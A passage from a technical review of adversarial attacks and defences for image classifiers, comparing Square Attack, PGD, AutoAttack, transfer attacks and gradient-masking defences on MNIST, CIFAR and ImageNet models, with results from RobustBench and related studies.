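| MNIST, trained against L∞ changes | L2, 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% (100 starts) | 16.7% |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ changes | L2, 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100 starts) | 2.4% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | L∞, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 starts) | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | L∞, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000 starts) | 2.6% |
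| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | L∞, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100 starts) | 7.2% |

The difference was larger still on a defence that averages a network's outputs over random points around the image. At ε = 8/255, robust accuracy under PGD was 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, compared with 15.8% and 0.4% under Square Attack.

Some black-box attacks were weaker than PGD. On the MNIST network at an L2 bound of 2.5, SignHunter left 94.9% accuracy and SimBA left 75.8%, both higher than after a single run of PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared Square Attack with the strongest white-box results then published on two standard adversarially trained MNIST networks, at an L∞ bound of 0.3. Square Attack was slightly weaker on one network, leaving 88.25% accuracy against 88.13% for the white-box attack, and slightly stronger on the other, leaving 92.58% against 93.33%. Each Square Attack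 result took up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or a million queries per image.

### How a gradient can mislead

PGD's poor results on the defended networks are typical of gradient masking. To see how masking works, suppose an image is a single brightness value of 0.50 and ε is 0.05, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.45 to 0.55. The margin loss is flat at 0.40 from 0.45 to 0.53, then falls linearly to −0.20 at 0.55. The loss is negative at the top of the range, so an adversarial example exists there.

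PGD starts at 0.50, where the gradient is zero, and never moves. NES doesn't move either, because adding and subtracting noise of about 0.001 gives the same loss. Square Attack's first query changes the value to 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability, and the attack succeeds at 0.55. If the value lands on 0.45, each later query has an even chance of moving it to 0.55.

A gentle slope in the margin loss can be worse for PGD than a flat stretch. If the loss fell slightly towards 0.45, PGD would follow the slope to 0.45, the wrong end of the range, and stop there.

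Restarting PGD from random points helps in this example, because a fifth of the allowed range lies beyond 0.53, where the gradient points the right way. At least one of ten starts would succeed with a probability of 89%. In an image with thousands of values, good starting points can be much rarer, which would explain why PGD needed so many starts against clean logit pairing and logit squeezing.

Real networks have flat stretches too, such as those Bhagoji and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 when they used the probability of the correct class. The design of a defence can also mask gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens: operations that have no useful gradient, such as rounding; randomness, which makes the gradient differ between runs; and very long computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing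 or grows out of control.

They also list five signs that masking is likely: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss, a larger bound does not raise the success rate, and an attack with no bound succeeds less than 100% of the time. *Square Attack*'s results on defended networks are clear cases of a black-box attack beating a white-box one.

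*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) contains an example of the last sign. A repeated gradient attack with a bound of 255/255, which allows any picture, still left one version of a small network, ResNet-20, with 16% accuracy. The attack used the usual cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't cover every case, so a network that shows none of them may still have masked gradients.

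### What an attacker with the weights can do about it

Athalye and colleagues conclude, like Carlini and colleagues, that an attacker who has the model's weights but does worse than a black-box attacker has chosen a poor attack and can choose another.

One remedy for misleading gradients is to change the loss, for example from probabilities to logits, as Bhagoji and colleagues did. Another is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), introduced by Athalye and colleagues. They run the image through the real network to get its prediction, but when computing the gradient they replace the component that masks it with a smooth approximation. If a defence cleans up an image and returns something very similar, the approximation can treat the cleaning step as if it did nothing. For defences that use randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

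Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so most small changes in brightness do not change the network's input. The defence's designers measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. The new attack, which used a smooth ramp in place of the encoding, reduced this to 0%.

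When the encoding's designers combined it with adversarial training, the model kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images transferred from another network, a sign that the white-box attack was following misleading gradients. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, and finds the same pattern in one of them, Hyperprior. Hyperprior holds up well against attacks that use gradients computed through the compressor, but its accuracy collapses under black-box attacks or when the attacker uses BPDA. For another compressor, CRDR, the attack that uses its true gradients is the strongest or close to it, so CRDR's resistance does not come mainly from gradient masking, although signs of masking appear at ε = 16/255.

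An attacker with the weights can also run Square Attack on a private copy of the model, with no query limit. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and keeping the best result for each image. If PGD fools images 1 to 60 out of 100 and Square Attack fools images 41 to 90, the white-box success rate is 90%, rather than the 60% from PGD alone. In principle, then, full access is never worse than black-box access, but in practice the attacker has to think of the right attack and have enough compute to run it.

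### Training a classifier by trial and error

Masking can also arise without an added component. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. Each network was rewarded for guessing the correct label, and half of its guesses during training were random. They compared it with a network of the same design given ordinary supervised training on the correct labels.

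On CIFAR-10, PGD left the ordinary six-layer network with 5.0% accuracy and the reinforcement-learning network with 55.8%. The L2 bound was 7.0, equivalent to changing every brightness value by about 32/255. That bound is large enough that 55.8% accuracy is a reason to doubt the attack.

Other attacks removed nearly all of the difference between the two networks. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, left the ordinary network with 15.4% accuracy and the reinforcement-learning network with 16.7%. APGD is also a white-box attack, so using the gradient better was enough to do this. Zou and colleagues then ran PGD on the ordinary network and sent the resulting images to the reinforcement-learning network, whose accuracy fell to 8.3%. This attack didn't use the reinforcement-learning network's weights, yet it lowered accuracy far more than running PGD directly on that network.

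They also report 11.6% and 12.0% accuracy under Square Attack, but these figures probably measure the combined effect of all four attacks in the AutoAttack test suite. AutoAttack normally runs each attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and Square Attack came last. The reported accuracies never rise from one attack to the next, which fits that procedure.

Measurements during the PGD attack help explain why it failed. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the ordinary network, so the steps added up, but about −0.2 on the reinforcement-learning network, so each step partly undid the one before. The reinforcement-learning network's gradients were also about six times smaller, which Zou and colleagues consider another obstacle. However, their L2 version of PGD rescales every gradient to the same step length, so the changes in direction probably matter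 more.

Reinforcement learning seemed to help when Zou and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. Under APGD, the combined network kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone. After all four attacks, the figures were 32.4% and 19.6%. They note that attacks designed specifically for such networks might do better.

### Defences that change only the scores

A defender can also create the opposite gap, by leaving the classifier alone and distorting the scores that it returns. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by a positive random number m, drawn afresh for each query. If pᵢ and pⱼ are the true probabilities of two classes, the returned ones satisfy

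p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m.

A ratio above 1 stays above 1, so the ranking of the classes, and therefore the predicted label, never changes, but the margin does. Suppose two classes have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, a true margin of 0.20. With m = 0.5, the attacker sees a margin of 0.10. A change that helps the attack then moves the true probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, but m is now 5, so the attacker sees a margin of 0.46. Square Attack would reject the change even though it halved the true margin.

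Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and 10,000 queries. With m between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 48.5%, SignHunter's from 100% to 21.4% and NES's from 99.3% to 56.9%.

Square Attack's remaining successes took only 14 queries on average. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found a median of 11 on the undefended ResNet-50. The defence probably has little effect on images for which the stripes or the first few squares are enough to fool the classifier, since the attacker hardly needs the scores to find those perturbations.

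Dashtbani and colleagues tested only score-based attacks, but their defense would not stop gradient attacks either. The multiplier does not change the label, so any image that fools the bare classifier also fools the defended one. An attacker with the weights can leave out the multiplier, run PGD on the rest of the model and submit the result. In the ImageNet test, Square Attack fooled the bare ResNet-50 on every image, so an attacker who ran it on a private copy could fool the defended service every time, with one query per image. The multiplier does not affect transfer attacks or decision-based attacks either.

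A score-based attacker can partly restore its success rate by sending each image several times and averaging the replies. In tests on CIFAR-10 with m between 0.5 and 10, averaging ten replies per step raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5%, and averaging 100 replies gave 74.1% on a smaller set of images. With three classes, an attacker could use fewer queries by following the ratio of log(p′ᵢ/p′ⱼ) to log(p′ᵢ/p′ₖ) instead of averaging. In the formula, m multiplies both logarithms, so the ratio does not depend on m. This method would fail if m were so large that the returned probabilities rounded to 0 and 1.

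AAA, a defence from 2022, distorts the margin without randomness. Its simplest version divides the range of margins into short intervals and reverses the order within each. With intervals of 0.1, a true margin of 0.28 appears as 0.22 and a true margin of 0.22 appears as 0.28, so a step that lowers the true margin within an interval appears to raise it. An attacker who knows this can raise the loss instead of lowering it. A later version, AAA-sine, therefore mixes stretches where the reported margin rises with the true margin and stretches where it falls.

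Two teams got around AAA-sine with the same method, which lowers the loss until progress stops, raises it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. In Dashtbani and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) report in *Dashed Line Defense* that the method reduced accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their defence breaks each interval into many short pieces, some rising and some falling, so that the attacker cannot tell which direction to follow.

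In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) use the classifier's own gradients to choose the returned probabilities, so that the slope an attacker infers points away from the true one. The label again stays the same. With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47.3% under random scaling and 99.4% without a defence. However, ordinary users also receive less accurate probabilities. On ImageNet, the probabilities changed by a total of 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 under random scaling.

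Javeri and colleagues also tried averaging and the alternating attack on a vision transformer, another type of image classifier. Averaging succeeded on 24.0% of ImageNet images and the alternating attack on 30.1%, compared with 33.8% for plain Square Attack. Neither attack suits this defence. It returns the same scores every time, so averaging ten sets of scores only uses up queries, and the alternating attack was designed to counter AAA-sine. An attack designed for this defence might do considerably better.

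## AutoAttack and Square Attack on adversarially trained models

Adversarial training usually leaves a classifier with gradients that an attacker can follow, so access to the weights should again be a clear advantage. On robust ImageNet models, Square Attack with 1,000 queries succeeds about a third to two fifths as often as AutoAttack, the standard test for defended classifiers. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack because researchers kept publishing defences that had survived only a badly tuned PGD attack.

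### The four parts of AutoAttack

The first two parts are versions of APGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, while APGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and shortens them when progress slows. In a 100-step run, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far.

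The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. If z_i is the logit of class i, the gradient of this loss is

−(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i.

When p_y is close to 1, all the weights in this expression are close to 0, and the computer may round the gradient to zero. A defence can cause this by multiplying its logits by a large number, which doesn't change the predicted labels.

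The other version uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

Suppose the three highest logits are 10, 7 and 4, and the correct class has the highest. Then p_y is about 0.95 and the DLR is −3/6 = −0.5. If the defender multiplies the logits by ten, 1 − p_y shrinks to about 10⁻¹³ and the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes, but the DLR stays at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss and tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

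In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, the choice of loss affected robust accuracy more than the step size did. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Changing APGD's loss to the untargeted DLR lowered it to 48.53%.

The third part, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), also uses gradients, but it searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary and then checks whether that change is within ε. It also tries nine target classes. The fourth part is one run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An image that survives all four parts has been through 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries.

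AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool. In an example from *RobustBench*'s documentation, the model correctly classifies 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images before any attack. APGD with cross-entropy loss fools it on 19 of the 46, and APGD with the DLR loss fools it on one of the remaining 27. That leaves 26 of the 50 images, a robust accuracy of 52%.

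Croce and Hein combined different kinds of attack in AutoAttack because each one fails badly on some model. On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD left accuracy at 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the targeted DLR loss. On another defence, k-winners-take-all, FAB didn't fool the model on any image, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

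### How much Square Attack adds

Papers often call AutoAttack a white-box attack, which is accurate in that running the whole suite requires the model's weights. But one of its four parts, Square Attack, is black-box, and AutoAttack's success rate includes every image that this part fools. A separate Square Attack run with at most 5,000 queries can therefore rarely achieve a higher success rate, except by chance.

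Croce and Hein also ran each of AutoAttack's four attacks separately on all the test images, which shows how much Square Attack achieves alone. The table below covers five adversarially trained models. Its last column is the accuracy lost to Square Attack divided by the accuracy lost to all four attacks together.

| Data and bound | Clean accuracy | After best gradient part | After Square Attack alone | After all four | Square's share of the loss |
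|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 98.53% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 59.23% | 28.48% | 34.26% | 28.42% | 81% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 27.6% | 46% |
| ImageNet, L2 3 | 55.3% | 28.3% | 46.6% | 28.3% | 32% |

On ImageNet, the full AutoAttack suite lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 points more than the best gradient attack alone, so treating AutoAttack as white-box makes almost no difference. On MNIST, it makes a difference of about two points because Square Attack, which is black-box, is the strongest attack in the suite.

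Square Attack's share is lower on larger images. It is similar on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size, and much smaller on ImageNet, whose images have about 49 times as many values. This is to be expected, because Square Attack's search is limited to 5,000 queries, while a gradient covers every pixel at once. However, the bounds and networks also differ between rows, so image size may not be the only reason.

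### RobustBench's rules and current leaders

*RobustBench* ranks defended models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, using ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

RobustBench accepts only models whose gradients are generally non-zero, whose predictions involve no randomness, and which run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude many defences that would mask gradients, including those that average their outputs over random points, on which Square Attack beat PGD by a wide margin. White-box attacks therefore have an advantage on RobustBench models partly because of how the benchmark selects models.

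AutoAttack still misses some gradient masking. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks finish, AutoAttack warns that its result may be unreliable. The benchmark's creators added this warning after testing a k-winners-take-all model. The model had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced this to 7.40%.

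The leaderboard also lists a best known robust accuracy, which includes results from attacks designed for a particular model. As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly and 73.71% under attack. The same network with an added component called MeanSparse scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but APGD combined with BPDA reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, so it ranked second. An ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

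A transfer attack produced one of the largest corrections. AutoAttack left 71.28% accuracy on a defence that adds a differential-equation block to an existing robust network. Evaluators then ran APGD on the original network and tested the resulting images on the defended one, which lowered the combined accuracy to 64.20%. The transfer attack needed no gradients from the added block, which suggests that the block had been interfering with AutoAttack.

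Robust accuracy is much lower on the harder datasets. The top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench had 42.66% in April 2026. Swin-L, a large transformer, led the ImageNet ranking that Djilani and colleagues used for their RobustBlack study, with 59.56%.

### Black-box attacks on nine robust ImageNet models

In RobustBlack, revised in February 2026, Djilani and colleagues tested 14 black-box attacks on nine models from RobustBench's ImageNet ranking, from Swin-L at the top to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 in 21st place. They used the same 5,000 validation images as RobustBench. All the attacks were untargeted, with ε = 4/255. Ten were transfer attacks, two combined surrogates with queries, and the other two were Square Attack and SignFlip. SignFlip is a decision-based attack that shrinks a change that causes misclassification and randomly flips the signs of some of its entries. Square Attack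 and SignFlip each had a limit of 1,000 queries per image.

The table shows success rates for the seven models with published figures for all three attacks. The three ResNets had standard adversarial training. The ConvNeXt models (convolutional networks) and Swin models (transformers) had a heavier version, with extensive pretraining and data augmentation, which alters the training images to add variety.

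| Victim model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | Square ÷ AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 37% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 33% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 33% |

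SignFlip, which uses only the model's predicted labels, achieves 5% to 10% of AutoAttack's success rate. Square Attack succeeds much more often with the same number of queries because it uses the model's output scores.

The AutoAttack column probably covers only images that the model first classified correctly, even though Djilani and colleagues define success more broadly. AutoAttack skips images that are already misclassified, so if the rates were shares of all images, ResNet-18's clean accuracy would have to be about 76%. That is implausibly high, since Croce and Hein measured 63.4% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a larger network. The ratios in the last column hold either way if both attacks were scored on the same images.

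A larger query budget would probably narrow the gap somewhat. In Croce and Hein's ImageNet test, Square Attack had 5,000 queries and its share was 46%, compared with 37% for ResNet-50 here. But they tested a different ResNet-50 and only 1,000 images, so the extra queries may not explain the whole difference.

Among models with standard adversarial training, larger ones were more robust. AutoAttack's success rate was 7.7 points lower on WideResNet-50-2 (69 million weights) than on ResNet-18 (12 million), and Square Attack's was 5.5 points lower. Size mattered less with the heavier training. Swin-L has more than twice as many weights as Swin-B, but AutoAttack's success rate was only 1.2 points lower on Swin-L, and Square Attack's was 0.1 points lower. With this many images, the standard error of a rate near 9% is about 0.4 points, so Square Attack's success rates on the four strongest models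 are too close to rank them.

The type of training seems to matter more than model size. WideResNet-50-2 and Swin-B are fairly close in size, with 69 and 88 million weights, but Square Attack succeeded on 15.09% of images against WideResNet-50-2 and 8.71% against Swin-B. These two models differ in architecture as well as training. However, architecture probably explains little of the difference, because the results for ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, which had the same training but different architectures, were within one percentage point of each other under both attacks.

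Square Attack may struggle against the heavily trained models because adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from most images, so each success would take more queries. Djilani and colleagues suggest instead that these models' decision boundaries differ from the surrogate's, but this can't be right, since Square Attack doesn't use a surrogate.

### What the 79% figure refers to

Djilani and colleagues also attacked an undefended ResNet-50, but they report Square Attack's success rate inconsistently. In their summary, it drops from 79.04% on the undefended model to 16.06% on the adversarially trained one. In their text, it is 79% after they raised ε to 16/255 and doubled the queries, which could be read as a result for the robust model.

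The summary's version is more likely. Its 16.06% matches the robust ResNet-50's rate at 4/255, so the 79.04% probably belongs to the undefended model at the same bound. That figure also fits Andriushchenko and colleagues' results for an undefended ResNet-50 at 4/255, since a limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped the slowest of their successful attacks.

A 79% success rate against the robust model at 16/255 would make Square Attack by far the strongest attack at that bound. But Djilani and colleagues write that only TREMBA, which uses queries to search a generator's latent space, exceeds 30% there. They may be referring only to the attacks in their test of larger bounds, whose tabulated results omit Square Attack and SignFlip, so the remark doesn't settle whether the 79% figure is for the robust model at 16/255.

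### Transfer attacks with ordinary surrogates

The ten transfer attacks almost completely failed on the nine robust models when the surrogate had ordinary training. None had a success rate above 2.92% on any of these models, although one attack, LGV, had fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 90.11% of images. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects several versions of it during that training.

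The two hybrid attacks did little better. BASES attacks ten surrogates at once and uses the victim's responses to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets. Its success rate was 81.08% on the undefended ResNet-50 and 2.83% on the robust one. TREMBA's rates were 89.56% and 3.56%. TREMBA could make about 4,000 queries, four times as many as Square Attack, but it searched among patterns learned from undefended networks.

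A larger bound helped all of these attacks, though mostly not by much:

| Attack | ResNet-50, ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Swin-L, ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (transfer) | 1.68% | 3.56% | 11.24% | 0.56% | 1.25% | 3.43% |
| TI-FGSM (transfer) | 2.81% | 5.62% | 17.95% | 1.14% | 2.43% | 6.84% |
| BASES (hybrid) | 2.83% | 5.09% | 13.76% | 1.26% | 2.18% | 4.79% |
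| TREMBA (hybrid) | 3.56% | 9.52% | 32.67% | 1.25% | 4.02% | 16.41% |

MI-FGSM takes repeated gradient-sign steps with momentum, and TI-FGSM blurs the gradient so that the change depends less on exact pixel positions. Even at four times the original bound, neither matched AutoAttack's success rate on the same models at 4/255.

Running more attack steps on the surrogate also made little difference. At 16/255, increasing the steps from 10 to 50 raised TI-FGSM's success rate from 17.95% to 20.32% on the robust ResNet-50 and from 6.84% to 6.97% on Swin-L. The extra steps improve the attack on the surrogate, but this helps little against the victim if the surrogate's gradients point in the wrong direction for it.

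Doubling the number of queries on ResNet-50 at 16/255 raised the success rate of BASES from 13.76% to 14.05% and that of TREMBA from 32.67% to 37.78%. Djilani and colleagues also call the effect of extra queries negligible, but TREMBA's gain of about five percentage points isn't. At the original bound of 4/255, even four times the usual budget brought TREMBA only to 5.24%.

### Robust surrogates

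An attacker can also download a robust model and use it as the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues compared an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with an adversarially trained one. For attacks that use several surrogates, they added a robust Swin-B. Each pair in the table lists the success rate with ordinary surrogates first, then with robust ones.

| Victim model | MI-FGSM | BASES | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
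| Robust ResNet-18 | 0.98% → 12.44% | 2.36% → 11.95% | 20.58% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.60% → 9.67% | 1.16% → 12.02% | 8.56% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.51% → 8.94% | 1.26% → 12.55% | 8.65% |
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 15.96% | 81.08% → 17.94% | probably 79% |

With robust surrogates, transfer-based attacks can outperform Square Attack on the two strongest victims here. BASES reaches a 12.55% success rate on Swin-L with only 20 rounds of feedback from the victim, almost half of AutoAttack's 25.98%. MI-FGSM sends no queries and does about as well as Square Attack does with 1,000. On ResNet-18, Square Attack remains well ahead.

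BASES had an advantage on Swin-L, since one of its surrogates was a smaller Swin model with the same kind of training. But this can't be the main reason for the improvement, because BASES did almost as well on ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-18, and MI-FGSM improved on all three models using only the WideResNet.

Gradient measurements support the same explanation. Across 1,000 images, a robust victim model's gradients aligned more closely with those of a robust surrogate than with those of an ordinary one, even when the two robust models had very different architectures.

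LGV's extra training removed the surrogate's robustness. Ten versions of the robust WideResNet collected by LGV had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while ten versions made by GHOST, which randomly perturbs the network's skip connections without retraining it, averaged 51.54%. Against Swin-L, switching to the robust surrogate raised GHOST's success rate from 0.53% to 8.16% but LGV's only from 1.10% to 1.57%. Both attacks started from the same network, so the benefit seems to come from the surrogate's robustness and not its architecture.

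Choosing the wrong surrogate can sharply reduce an attack's success rate. Robust surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.42 points on robust victims but lowered them by 35.19 points on the undefended ResNet-50. *RobustBench* also reports that attacks transfer poorly from robust models to ordinary ones. However, it finds strong transfer from ordinary models to robust ones, which Djilani and colleagues do not find. *RobustBench* mostly analyzes CIFAR-10 models, so the smaller images or the larger perturbation bound could explain the disagreement.

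### The ensemble in second place

The model ranked second on ImageNet combines a robust network with an ordinary one to gain accuracy on unmodified images. Its robust accuracy was 58.50%, just below Swin-L's 59.56%, and AutoAttack's success rate was 25.48%, slightly lower than on Swin-L. But with ordinary surrogates, BASES succeeded on 4.77% of images, its highest rate on any of the nine models and nearly four times its rate on Swin-L. MI-FGSM succeeded on 2.03%, compared with 0.56% on Swin-L and 1.28% on ResNet-18, the lowest-ranked model.

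Djilani and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary network inside the ensemble. An image that fools an ordinary surrogate often fools that network too, and the network's mistake can change the combined prediction, presumably when the robust network has low confidence.

Their results with robust surrogates support this explanation. These surrogates resemble the robust half of the ensemble, and attacks built on them fooled the ensemble slightly less often than they fooled Swin-L. MI-FGSM succeeded on 7.59% of images for the ensemble and 8.94% for Swin-L, while BASES succeeded on 11.77% for the ensemble and 12.55% for Swin-L.

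The ensemble's weakness also depends on the bound. Djilani and colleagues say their findings about the defences hold at larger ε, but at 16/255 every transfer attack succeeded less often on the ensemble than on any of the three robust ResNets. MI-FGSM, for example, succeeded 6.23% of the time on the ensemble and 12.40% on ResNet-18. One possible reason is that a larger change can overcome the ResNets' own defences, so the ordinary network inside the ensemble matters less. The ensemble was still easier to fool than the Swin and ConvNeXt models.

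## Convolutional networks and transformers under the same attacks

Most image classifiers are one of two types. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the picture, so its early layers compare only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and compares patches that may lie far apart. White-box attacks at the usual perturbation bounds fool both types when they have no defence. Black-box attackers tend to need more queries against newer designs, including most transformers. But newer designs also use newer training methods, and researchers developed most attacks on convolutional networks, so it's hard to tell how many of the extra queries are due to the architecture.

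### The query cost of five networks

Zheng and colleagues compared five undefended ImageNet networks in BlackboxBench. ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3 are older convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-T is a newer one that borrows design ideas from transformers, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer that processes images in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The attacks were untargeted, with ε = 0.03 (about 8/255) and at most 10,000 queries per image.

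Difficulty here is the average number of queries divided by the success rate, so a higher value means a model is harder to attack. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 had higher values than the older networks for most of the attacks, both score-based and decision-based.

This measure probably understates the differences, because the average covers only successful attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of images for one network and 50% for another, with an average of 1,000 queries per success on both. The measure gives 1,111 and 2,000, which makes the second network 1.8 times as hard. But an attacker also pays for the failures. If each failure uses up the whole budget B, and s is the success rate, the real cost per success is

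average queries + B · (1 − s)/s,

or 2,111 queries for the first network and 11,000 for the second. The second network is then 5.2 times as hard.

The newer networks are also more accurate. ViT-B/16 classifies 81.07% of ordinary validation images correctly and ResNet-50 76.13%. Zheng and colleagues list 83.62% for ConvNeXt, but that figure is for the larger ConvNeXt-S, so it is unclear which version they attacked. The success rate covers only images that the attacked network first classified correctly, so the rates for the more accurate networks include some images that the others got wrong. Those extra images probably lie close to a decision boundary and are easy to attack. Including them should make the newer networks look weaker, so it can't explain why those networks were harder to attack.

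### Differences among convolutional networks

The number of queries an attack needs also varies among convolutional networks, and the ranking of the networks depends on what the attacker sees. BlackboxBench's public leaderboard gives average query counts for four undefended CIFAR-10 networks. The attacks below are evidently targeted, since some averages in the leaderboard's tables exceed 10,000 queries, the benchmark's limit for untargeted attacks. RayS is a decision-based attack that searches for a good direction without estimating a gradient. Success rates are 100% unless another figure is shown.

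| Attack | What it reads | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | scores | 488 | 605 | 585 | 844 (94.8%) |
| SignHunter | scores | 746 | 857 | 812 | 1,197 (94.3%) |
| NES | scores | 2,198 (98.0%) | 2,436 (97.8%) | 2,180 (96.6%) | 2,985 (87.9%) |
| SignFlip | top label | 2,204 | 2,083 | 1,895 | 1,786 |
| RayS | top label | 2,063 | 1,982 | 1,766 | 1,724 |

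Of the four architectures, Inception-v3 is the hardest to fool with the score-based attacks and the easiest with the two decision-based ones. A single ranking by "robustness to queries" would hide this difference. One possible reason for it is that Inception-v3's scores are less informative far from the decision boundary, while the boundary is no further away, but the query counts alone aren't enough to confirm that.

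Inception-v3 also resisted Square Attack best on ImageNet, where it takes larger images than the other networks. But all CIFAR-10 images are the same size, so image size can't be the whole explanation.

These differences are small compared with the effect of adversarial training. For Square Attack, the number of queries divided by the success rate is 1.8 times as high on Inception-v3 as on VGG-19. On one adversarially trained network in the same table, it is more than 130 times as high as on ResNet-50.

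### The boundary pictures

Zheng and colleagues attribute the greater difficulty of attacking ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 to smoother decision boundaries. They chose three ImageNet photos at random, took the plane through them, and coloured each point by the label the network gives it. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 divide the plane into large, smooth regions, while ResNet-50 and VGG-19 break it into fragments, where an attacker should reach another class sooner.

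Like the benchmark's plots of easy and hard images, these flat slices can miss a nearby boundary that lies in another direction. They also cover a much larger area than the attacker can reach. If two unrelated photos typically differ by 0.3 per brightness value, they are about 116 apart in L2 distance. An attack with ε = 0.03 can move an image by at most 11.6, a tenth of that distance. The regions can therefore look smooth at this scale even when an adversarial image is very close by.

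### When the surrogate is the victim

The white-box results come from a transfer experiment. Zheng and colleagues used twelve networks, three each from the convolutional families ResNet and ConvNeXt and the transformer families ViT and Swin. They built untargeted attacks on each network and tested them on all twelve, again with ε = 0.03. In 12 of the 144 resulting pairs, the surrogate and the victim are the same network, so these attacks are white-box.

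White-box attacks (the diagonal) succeeded against all twelve models, and the newer transformers and convolutional networks were no safer than the old ResNets. The query attacks used the same perturbation bound and the same untargeted goal, so architecture appears to affect how hard it is for black-box attacks to succeed more than whether white-box attacks can succeed.

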